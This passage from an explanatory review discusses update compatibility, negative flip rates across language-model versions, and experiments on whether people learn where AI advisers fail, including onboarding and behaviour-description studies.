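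They also tried two versions of *D* that compare the new model's probabilities with the old model's instead of with the correct label. Imitation dissonance does this on every case, so it trains the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes. Strict imitation does it only where the old model was right, but if the old model gave the correct label a probability of only 0.6, the new one is still penalised for being more certain. Their original version, which penalises errors directly, did best on all three tasks. They suggest that imitation did worse because the old models were less accurate and their probabilities were unreliable.

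The researchers raised λc in steps and traced how ranking quality fell as compatibility rose. The curves were fairly flat over their first half, so a developer could make an update more compatible with little loss of quality. Quality fell more sharply towards full compatibility. The best point on the curve depends on how much new errors hurt the people who use the system, which the loss function doesn't measure.

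The penalty also can't make up for bad training data. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on a set of small photographs after swapping some labels between cars and trucks. The penalty made the new model more accurate and more compatible, but accuracy on cars and trucks was often below the overall figure and never reached what the new model achieved with clean labels.

Hatherley raises two further difficulties with compatibility. If the patient population has changed, tying the new model to the old one limits how far it can adapt, which can work against the purpose of the update. Preserving the old model's successes also requires knowing the right answers. Doctors have no agreed definition or test for sepsis, for example, so a developer can't reliably tell which of the old model's sepsis predictions were correct.

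A developer could tell users what has changed instead of constraining the model. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that list changes to the error boundary, among other things, but points out that keeping them current would be impractical for a system that changes every other day. Bansal and colleagues say that an update can change more cases than anyone could relearn, and that the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand. According to *What Lies Beneath?* (2025), developers often release updates with little or no announcement because they can't test a new model on every specialised use.

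Developers also cannot assume that users will respond to indirect signs of a change. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when a model's explanations changed with an update, people were just as likely to adopt its recommendations as before, though the change could affect how much they said they trusted the model and how satisfied they were with it.

### Negative flips in language models

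A negative flip is a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. If the negative flip rate is measured as a share of the cases the old model got right, it equals one minus the compatibility score. In the doctor's example, it is 20/950, or 2.1%.

Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which makes little difference if the old model was accurate but a large difference if it was not. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) do this in *MUSCLE*. The small language model Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, and its successor Phi 1.5 solved 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of 2%, but those flips make up 59% of the problems that Phi 1 had solved, so the compatibility score is only 0.41.

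Their results also show how much can change while average accuracy stays almost the same. They adapted the models Llama 1 and Llama 2 to HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Llama 1 got 72.7% of the questions right and Llama 2 got 72.9%. But on 10.3% of the questions, Llama 1 was right and Llama 2 was wrong. The reverse happened on a slightly larger share, so about one answer in five changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

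MUSCLE was an early attempt to prevent this. Developers often specialise a language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each task. When they replace the underlying model, they have to train a new adapter. MUSCLE trains this new adapter further, using both the old and new task models as teachers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, it checks whether the adapter predicts that token correctly. If so, training moves the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new model. Otherwise, it moves them towards those of the old model.

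On HellaSwag, this cut negative flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 from 10.3% of questions to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. Roughly 60% of the reduction in flips comes from making fewer errors overall, since flips would have dropped to about 7.8% if they had fallen only in proportion to all errors. The rest comes from a smaller share of the errors being new.

The gain in accuracy seems to be an exception to the trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both models, much as a vote among several models is often more accurate than any one of them. MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, it slightly increased negative flips on HellaSwag. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered accuracy on the maths problems by three percentage points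 and hardly reduced flips.

The number of flips also depends on which cases the new model copies from the old one. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, MUSCLE reduced flips between the two Llama models by 34%. Copying the old model in every case reduced them by 26%, and copying it only where it was right, much as in strict imitation, reduced them by 20%.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that consistency is valuable even when both models are wrong. A user may have learned to cope with a particular wrong answer, and that workaround stops working if the new model gives a different wrong answer. They therefore propose a broader rate that also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. By this argument, users could sometimes benefit when a new model imitates the old one's mistakes, which Bansal and colleagues treat as a defect. Suppose a doctor knows that a model always overestimates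 one group's risk and mentally lowers the score. If a new model underestimates that risk, the doctor's correction would make the error worse. But *MUSCLE* measures only the models' answers, so it gives no evidence of how often people have such workarounds or how much they lose when the model changes.

### Flip rates across recent updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips across five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of update and test. Even so, every update lost some of its predecessor's correct answers. These rates are shares of the old model's successes, so subtracting them from 100% gives the compatibility score:

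| Test | Kind of task | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate science | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder maths | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Programming | 10.1% | 14.0% |

The multiple-choice rates probably overstate what a user would lose. On GPQA the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old model's correct answers must have been lucky. A new model that guesses differently has lost no ability, and no user could have learned to rely on the old guesses. The models also have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and came out between late 2023 and early 2025. Today's leading models make far fewer errors on tests like these, so fewer flips are possible.

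The maths results are harder to attribute to chance. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on MATH rose by 7.5 percentage points, but the new model failed on 180 of the 3,437 problems that the old one had solved.

If flips happened only where the old model had been unsure, careful users might already have been checking those cases. Sheng and Lu tested this by ranking the old model's correct answers by its confidence. On MMLU-Pro, when they compared a flipped answer with one that stayed right, the flipped answer had lower confidence 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval the range was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, though each update had only 10 to 17 flips. A user who trusted a programming model most when it was most confident would have had little protection from these flips.

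Developers could also keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests, using either the new model's low confidence or a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differed. They give results for three updates:

| Update and test | Flips caught by low confidence | Flips caught by comparing models | Change in accuracy when comparing models |
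|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Random selection would catch about 10% of flips. Catching more doesn't guarantee better answers overall, because the old model gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. Only the Gemma update clearly gained, and the method repaired five of its 17 flips. Sheng and Lu also chose the measure for each update after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

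They didn't test the fallback with users, who might find the combined system harder to learn than either model alone. The combined system's error boundary depends on where each model fails and which model handles each request. If users can't see which model answered, requests that look alike may get answers of different quality. The errors would then look random, much like the two-sided errors that CAJA players hardly learned to handle.

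## How much people learn on realistic tasks

CAJA players could catch Marvin's mistakes only by learning about Marvin. On real tasks, people can also look at the case and form their own opinion. This helps them catch errors, but makes it harder for researchers to tell what people have learned about the system. Someone who rejects bad advice may know where the system fails, or may be good at the task.

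### Judging blood vessels with an assistant

Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether each vessel is flowing or stalled. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players for an experiment reported in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. The players judged 20 videos for practice and another 40 without help. They then judged 40 with advice from a simulated assistant and saw the right answer after each one, so they could learn how the assistant behaved. For the last 40, they got the advice but no answers. Half the videos in each stage showed stalled vessels.

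Each player had one of three versions of the assistant. All three were right about 30 of every 40 videos, but they made different mistakes:

| Version | Errors on flowing vessels | Errors on stalled vessels | Accuracy of "flowing" advice | Accuracy of "stalled" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 75% | 75% |
| Mostly misses stalls | 1 | 9 | 68% | 92% |
| Mostly false alarms | 9 | 1 | 92% | 68% |

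With either lopsided version, a player could have learned to be more suspicious of one answer than the other. That rule is very short and depends only on the advice, which was on the screen. The errors were two-sided, like the ones CAJA players hardly learned to handle, but a player who kept count during the 40 videos with feedback would have seen nine mistakes of one kind and one of the other. If both kinds were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

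Few players noticed a pattern in the assistant's errors. At the end, 72% said they did not know, or were unsure, what types of errors it was making. Of the 33 people who used a lopsided version and answered a question about where it made more errors, 21 thought the errors were evenly split, nine correctly named the worse side and three named the wrong one. People who had used the balanced version were about as likely to say "evenly split" (12 of 19). By then, the players had gone 40 videos without being shown the right answer, which may have weakened their memory of what they had noticed earlier. Inkpen and colleagues had also deliberately told them nothing about the assistant's errors, whereas an employer could explain the errors in training before anyone used the system.

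Even so, players coped better with some mistakes than with others. They agreed with about 32% of the wrong advice from the version that mostly gave false alarms, and with about 52% from the version that mostly missed stalls. This looks like learning, but the players' own abilities can explain it. When they worked alone, they were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. Those who later got the false-alarm version had misjudged 23% of flowing vessels and 41% of stalled ones. If its ten mistakes fell on videos of average difficulty, these players would have made about 9 × 0.23 + 1 × 0.41 = 2.5 of them without any advice. The same calculation for each version gives:

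| Version | Wrong answers players would have given anyway | Wrong advice they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false alarms | 25% | 32% |
| Balanced | 34% | 44% |
| Mostly misses stalls | 42% | 52% |

The advice raised players' agreement with wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in every version. The differences between versions existed before the players had encountered the assistant.

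### Who gained from the advice

The researchers divided the players into three groups by their accuracy on the 40 videos they judged alone. The assistant was right 75% of the time.

| Group | Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

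The weakest players were close to guessing when they worked alone. They gained the most from the advice, but would have done even better by accepting all of it. The strongest players rejected four-fifths of the wrong advice, but they were no more accurate than before. They probably rejected it because they could already see the right answer, and so had little need of an assistant.

In the middle group, 20 players improved, two stayed the same and 11 got worse. Inkpen and colleagues take this as a sign that people about as accurate as the AI struggle to decide when to use it. But chance could produce much the same pattern, because with only 40 videos in each stage, the change in one player's score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the advice had helped every player in this group by 6 points, about nine of the 33 would still have scored lower the second time.

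Across all players, accuracy did not differ significantly between versions. In the middle group, however, players with the false-alarm version improved from 70% to 80%, while those with the other two versions improved by about 4 points. The false-alarm version made most of its mistakes on flowing vessels, which these players could judge for themselves. Only eight people were in this subgroup, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

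When the researchers asked players how they had used the advice, 19 said they followed it when they were unsure, and ten said they took a second look when it disagreed with them. Both habits are sensible, and neither requires a mental model of the assistant. They work well if the assistant is strong on the videos that people find hard. But if people and the assistant tend to fail on the same videos, unsure players will turn to the assistant when it is least reliable.

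### Do people and AI do better together?

If people could learn a system's error boundary and act on it, they should often do better with the system than either the person or the system would alone. Researchers call this synergy. It is harder to achieve than an improvement over the person working alone, which the weakest Stall Catchers players easily achieved with the system.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval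 −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments on two tasks in which an AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help.

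The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Stall Catchers partly supports this, since the strongest players were best at telling good advice from bad. But people could do this without learning anything about the AI. A person who recognises most birds can see that a label is wrong without knowing which birds the AI tends to confuse.

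Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to synergy. This is surprising if the main obstacle is that people can't tell where an AI is weak, because both are supposed to help them see this.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the research. This time, the improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI gave explanations, though the experiments with explanations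 may have differed in other ways.

Neither analysis shows that people are unable to learn a system's errors, because one would also expect negative synergy if people had little chance to learn them.

### When people find out the right answer

Outcome feedback means being told the right answer after each case. Without it, a person has no direct way to find out which advice was wrong. CAJA players got it every round. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only ten of the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis gave it. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

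They then estimated synergy separately for results with and without feedback:

| Results | Number | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made the largest difference when people also saw explanations. Without explanations, the researchers found no clear difference. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. This is plausible because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who later find out the answer was wrong may learn which explanations to distrust.

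These data don't establish that teams given explanations and feedback outperform the better of the person and the AI working alone, because the interval for that condition includes zero. The 24 results also come from only four studies. In one, people predicted whether offenders would be convicted again. In another, they classified beer and Amazon reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test.

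The comparison is also correlational. None of the 74 studies assigned some people to get feedback and others to go without, so the studies that gave it may have had better results for other reasons, such as tasks that suited people better. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was a full point of *g* higher where people were better than the AI than where the AI was better. Berger and colleagues found a gap of 0.60 between explanations with and without feedback, so a moderate difference in tasks could account for much of it. They checked for this by adding the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to their model, one at a time. Feedback still went with higher synergy in all 12 versions. The check can't rule out unrecorded differences, or several recorded ones acting together.

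Even if researchers assigned feedback at random, they couldn't be sure what people had learned, because feedback on a bird picture teaches people about birds as well as about the AI. They would have to separate the two, perhaps by first training everyone on the task until they stopped improving.

These figures may also understate learning, because most studies report one average for the whole session, including the early cases, when people knew nothing about the AI. Berger and colleagues found three datasets that recorded every decision in order. In these, people agreed more over time with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals.

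### Beliefs that stay put after feedback

Feedback helps people only if they take it in. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. On every trial, they saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

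In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the reported belief did not change at all. On average, reports moved about half as far as a standard rule for learning from evidence would have moved them. But among the reports that changed, the movement was about 95% of what the rule prescribed. The low average therefore came largely from reports that stayed where they were. (Leaving out the unchanged reports would raise the figure whatever people were thinking, so it doesn't show that they were nearly perfect learners on the other trials.)

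An unchanged report need not mean that the person learned nothing. The rule itself often calls for very small changes. It treats a person's starting belief, *p*₀, as if it came from *S* earlier trials. After *c* successes and *f* failures, the new belief should be

(*S* × *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Suppose *S* is 10, and someone who has seen nine trials believes the AI is right 70% of the time. A success on the next trial should raise this estimate to 71.5%, and a failure should lower it to 66.5%. A person who thinks in round numbers might leave the slider at 70 in both cases. People were more likely to move the slider when the outcome was further from what they had predicted, as one would expect if small changes went unreported.

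Rounding can't explain everything. Some people never moved the slider in all 30 trials, and their reports stayed about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy from the start of a task to the end. Everyone else began about equally far off but ended 21 points away. Those who never moved the slider may have ignored the feedback, or they may have learned from it and not bothered to report it.

The slider also can't show whether people learned where the AI fails, because it records only one overall probability. If Biswas and colleagues had given CAJA players a slider, a player who knew that Marvin was right 80% of the time would have left it at 80 even after working out that Marvin erred only on small circles. To detect such learning, researchers would have to ask about particular kinds of case.

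### Losing trust in the whole system

People who see a system fail may trust it less everywhere instead of learning where it fails. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed how strong this reaction can be. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

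The model was more accurate than the participants, but its forecasts still missed a student's true rank by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for people's own. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. They were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at about 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.1, while seeing their own errors hardly affected their confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

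This is nearly the opposite of learning an error boundary, which lets a person keep using a system where it works. But Dietvorst and colleagues gave people only an all-or-nothing choice. Someone who had worked out which students the model misjudged could not use it for only the others, so the experiment couldn't have detected that kind of learning. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers loosened this restriction and found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

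The Stall Catchers players showed a similar reaction. After the stage with feedback, they rated the assistant's performance at 2.45 out of 5 and their own at 3.19, although it was right more often than they had been on their own. After 40 more videos without feedback, they rated the assistant at 3.32. It was making as many mistakes as before, but players could no longer see which answers were wrong.

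Other experiments have found no general dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions and showed no systematic preference for the human ones. These results don't contradict Dietvorst and colleagues, because people can start with a high opinion of algorithms and quickly lose it. Dietvorst's participants became averse to the model only after watching it err.

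In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) let people choose when to use an aid. In one experiment, 162 students judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right, and could ask for advice that they knew was right 70% of the time. Working alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and did little better than guessing on hard ones. By the acceptance rule, they should have ignored the aid on easy displays and used it on hard ones. They asked for it more often on hard trials (30% to 40%, depending on their training) than on easy ones (8%).

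Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students, from this experiment and a later one, who had asked for advice on easy displays near the start, where they could see for themselves whether it was wrong. Those who had seen more mistakes did not go on to avoid the aid on hard displays. The researchers think this is because the students already expected it to be wrong 30% of the time. Participants in the 2015 studies had heard that the model was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", so its errors may have surprised them more.

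The students used the aid selectively, but they had not learned an error boundary, because the aid was equally accurate on easy and hard displays and only their own ability varied. They also used it too little. They were right on 61% of hard trials, and would have been right on 70% if they had always followed the aid. Practising on hard displays beforehand led them to ask for help more often, presumably because they found out how badly they did. Showing them a summary of their scores after each block of trials made no overall difference.

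*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) comes closer to testing the difference between selective and general distrust, because its AI does have a weak region. In the experiment, 90 people played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe, with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves. Some saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry before they decided, and others saw only charts of the planned descent.

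People who had the extra information agreed with wrong advice significantly less often. They agreed with correct advice no less often, and their ratings of the AI's abilities were not significantly lower. To people who couldn't see the weather, the same failures would have looked random, however carefully they watched.

But the weather also affected whether it was safe to land. Participants who saw a dust storm could reject the AI's advice because the landing looked dangerous, without having noticed that the AI did badly in storms. Each person made only ten decisions, and the AI failed on about four of them. If people were learning where the AI failed, they should have rejected more of its bad advice towards the end than at the beginning, but the researchers reported averages over all ten decisions, which can't show whether this happened.

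## Teaching people where a classifier fails before they use it

Most Stall Catchers players failed to notice what kind of mistakes their assistant made, even after 40 videos with feedback. A developer who knows where a system is weak could instead teach users this before they rely on it, which researchers call onboarding. For this to work, the developer has to decide what to teach, and users have to recognise the weak cases and do something better than accept the system's answer.

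### Choosing the examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) built a short course from exemplars, cases that each represent a wider group. To choose the exemplars, they needed a model of how a lesson changes what a person does.

In their model, a user starts with a habit, or prior, such as using the AI whenever they are unsure of their own answer. Each lesson then gives them an example *z*ᵢ to remember, along with the right decision for it (use the AI or don't). When a new case *z* arrives, the user recalls every example that is similar enough:

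***K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > γᵢ**

Here *K* measures similarity, and γᵢ is the threshold for that example. A lower threshold makes the lesson apply more widely. If the user recalls one example, they apply its lesson. If they recall several with conflicting lessons, they take a weighted vote in which more similar examples count for more. If they recall none, they use the prior. The researchers took this idea from work in cognitive science suggesting that people decide by remembering similar experiences.

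As in the acceptance rule, the right decision for a case depends on the user's accuracy as well as the AI's. A lesson therefore doesn't help where a user's habits already lead to the right choice, even if the AI does badly there.

A greedy algorithm picks the lessons one at a time. It simulates the user's decisions on a set of cases with known answers, tries every example with every possible threshold, and keeps the pair that removes the most errors. It then repeats the search with that lesson in place, so the next lesson addresses the errors that remain. The developer can also require that most or all of the cases a lesson covers have the same right decision, since a person would struggle to make sense of a lesson whose advice kept changing from case to case.

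Choosing lessons greedily can miss the best set. But if every region is fully consistent and users learn exactly the regions intended, the greedy lessons achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the error reduction that the best set of the same size would. For example, if an untaught user makes 30 errors and the best nine lessons would leave 10, nine greedy lessons would leave at most 17.

In one set of simulations, users relied on the AI too much. Without lessons, their accuracy was 16.7 percentage points below what they would have reached by always choosing correctly when to rely on the AI. Thirty lessons narrowed the gap to 6.4 points. But when the algorithm that selected the lessons had no information about which cases users got wrong by themselves, the gap was still 13.5 points. A developer who knows only where the AI fails may therefore choose poor lessons.

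### What people learned from the lessons

Each lesson has four steps. The user first answers a question or hands it to the AI. They then see the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have relied on the AI. Next, they see two cases near the edge of the region, one inside and one outside, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally, they write a rule in their own words, describing the region and whether to trust the AI there.

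Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on questions about Wikipedia passages. They removed a helpful sentence from each passage so people would sometimes need the AI. A real question-answering model had only a few small regions of error, so they simulated one instead. The questions covered 11 topics, such as plants, films and politics, and the simulated model was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

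The researchers divided 150 people into three groups of 50. One group took nine of these lessons. Another studied 18 examples with highlights from LIME, a tool that marks the words that most influence a model's answer, and wrote rules for nine of them. The third group had no lessons. Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback, and the AI was right on seven of them. People in the two taught groups could hand a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first, so they had to rely on what they had learned and on their own rules, which were shown on the screen. The untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding.

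The scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 100. The AI alone scored 46.7.

| Group | People | Overall | When answering themselves | When using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar lessons, all | 50 | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Exemplar lessons, wrote accurate rules | 25 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Exemplar lessons, wrote other rules | 25 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
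| LIME lessons | 50 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No lessons, saw the AI's answers | 50 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, people who took the exemplar lessons did no better than people who had none. The untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, so the lessons may have made up for not having them. The experiment can't show how much the lessons helped, because it had no group with neither lessons nor answers.

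Half of the people who took the exemplar lessons wrote accurate rules, such as that the AI is bad at questions about plants. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong thing. One wrote "The AI isn't good at comparing media release dates", but the AI failed on every question about films. The other 11 wrote nothing relevant. Only 14 of the 50 people in the LIME group wrote accurate rules, which suggests that the contrasting cases and typical words helped people see how widely a lesson applied.

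People with accurate rules scored nine points higher than the rest of their group. The researchers could randomly assign who received which lessons but not who understood them, so some of this gap may come from careful readers being better both at working out the rules and at answering questions about a passage.

Even people with accurate rules often used the AI on questions it got wrong. Someone who followed a complete set of correct rules would score 100 on the questions they handed to the AI. These people scored 53.4, and choosing questions at random would have given 46.7. They used the AI on 53% of questions, so they must have handed over roughly 61% of the questions it got right and 47% of those it got wrong. The two topics missing from the lessons explain little of this, because the whole taught group scored only 51.4 when using the AI on the nine topics the lessons covered.

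Some people may not have recognized that a question belonged to the topic in their rule. Others may have known that the AI was bad at a topic but clicked the button anyway, because the passage was long and they had no answer of their own.

### Finding regions and putting them into words

If half of users can't put the lesson into words, the developer could write it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm, IntegrAI, that automates this, and tests it with real AI models.

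The algorithm needs data on people as well as on the AI. The researchers first had people do the task alone, to see where they made mistakes, and then with the AI, to see when they relied on it without having been trained.

IntegrAI next turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar cases lie close together. For photographs, it uses a model called CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so cases that lie together are likely to share a description. A region has a centre *c*, a radius ρ and a weight *w* for each number in the list. A case with embedding *e* belongs to the region if

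**Σ *w*ⱼ²(*e*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)² < ρ²**

The list also includes the AI's output, so a region can cover only the night-time photographs where the AI says "yes". The algorithm adjusts the centre, radius and weights to find the region where following one piece of advice ("use the AI" or "ignore it") would most improve on people's existing habits. It then looks for the next region, given the earlier ones. Size limits keep a region from covering only a handful of cases or nearly all of them.

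A language model, GPT-3.5, then describes each region. It writes a first description from captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside. The algorithm finds the outside case that best fits this description and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a new description.

One region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The captions mentioned cars when there were any but never mentioned their absence, so the first description covered night-time highways in general. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description began to distinguish clear highways from busy streets. Another round produced "uncongested highway". In a separate test on regions defined by a single object, examples from outside the region made the descriptions more accurate. Without them, the algorithm described a set of apple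 pictures as "fruit". Extra rounds of counterexamples helped only slightly.

A good description is of limited use if the region is wrong. To check the regions IntegrAI found, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses and compared those regions with the true ones. Their measure averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for a perfect match. IntegrAI scored 0.41 on exam questions but only 0.06, barely above chance, on road photographs. It still did better than three other methods.

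### Where onboarding helped and where it didn't

The onboarding began with a card describing the AI, including its overall accuracy and the groups of cases where it did unusually well or badly. Users then worked through an example from each region and got feedback. They also saw a description of the region, advice for it, how accurate people and the AI were there, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

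The researchers tried this on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. Some people also saw a recommendation with each case, telling them whether to rely on the AI and describing the region the case belonged to.

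| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With simpler onboarding | 80.4% | Not tested |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, and people took 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. They were more accurate on average than people alone or the AI alone, so this is one of the few experiments in which training seems to have produced synergy.

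It is less clear that people gained by learning the regions. The simpler onboarding gave them examples and feedback, with regions from another method and no descriptions. It raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which was not a significant improvement, but the 2.2-point gap between it and the full version was not reliable either, with a standard error of about 1.9. Some of the gain from full onboarding may therefore have come from practice at spotting blurred traffic lights. IntegrAI also did poorly at recovering known regions in these photographs, which is another reason to doubt that learning the regions helped.

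All participants saw the card, including those in the "person with AI" condition. They already knew something about where the AI was weak, so the experiment measures what the lessons added.

Onboarding made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was 20 percentage points more accurate than people and because GPT-3.5's explanations were convincing. Under the acceptance rule, a person who is right 53% of the time should override the AI only in subjects where it is right less often than that. Even if the AI is much less accurate in algebra than in history, the person should still accept its answers in both subjects as long as its accuracy in each is above 53%.

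Some of the lessons would also have been hard to use. According to one recommendation, the AI was often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". This resembles the boundaries with several separate parts that CAJA players found hard to learn. Even a user who remembered it would have trouble deciding which questions it covered.

Showing recommendations alongside the questions seemed to lower accuracy by about five points, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The recommendations also added six seconds per question. In the traffic-light task, adding recommendations to onboarding brought no further gain. People given both onboarding and recommendations pressed the "use AI answer" button on 66.5% of photographs, compared with 25.5% for people given only onboarding, and were about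 as accurate as the AI alone.

### Telling users at the moment of decision

Users don't have to remember or recognise a weakness if the system can flag each case it affects. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", which are short statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recommend keeping the descriptions simple, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making sure users can act on them.

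The experiment had 225 participants, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no AI, a simulated AI, and the same AI with descriptions of its behaviour. Each person judged 30 cases: 20 ordinary ones and five from each of two groups on which the AI performed poorly. The AI was right on 19 of the ordinary cases, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw.

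| Task | Weak group, 40% accurate | Weak group, 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker |

People with the AI and descriptions were more accurate than people with no AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people with the AI alone, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that the descriptions improved overall accuracy.

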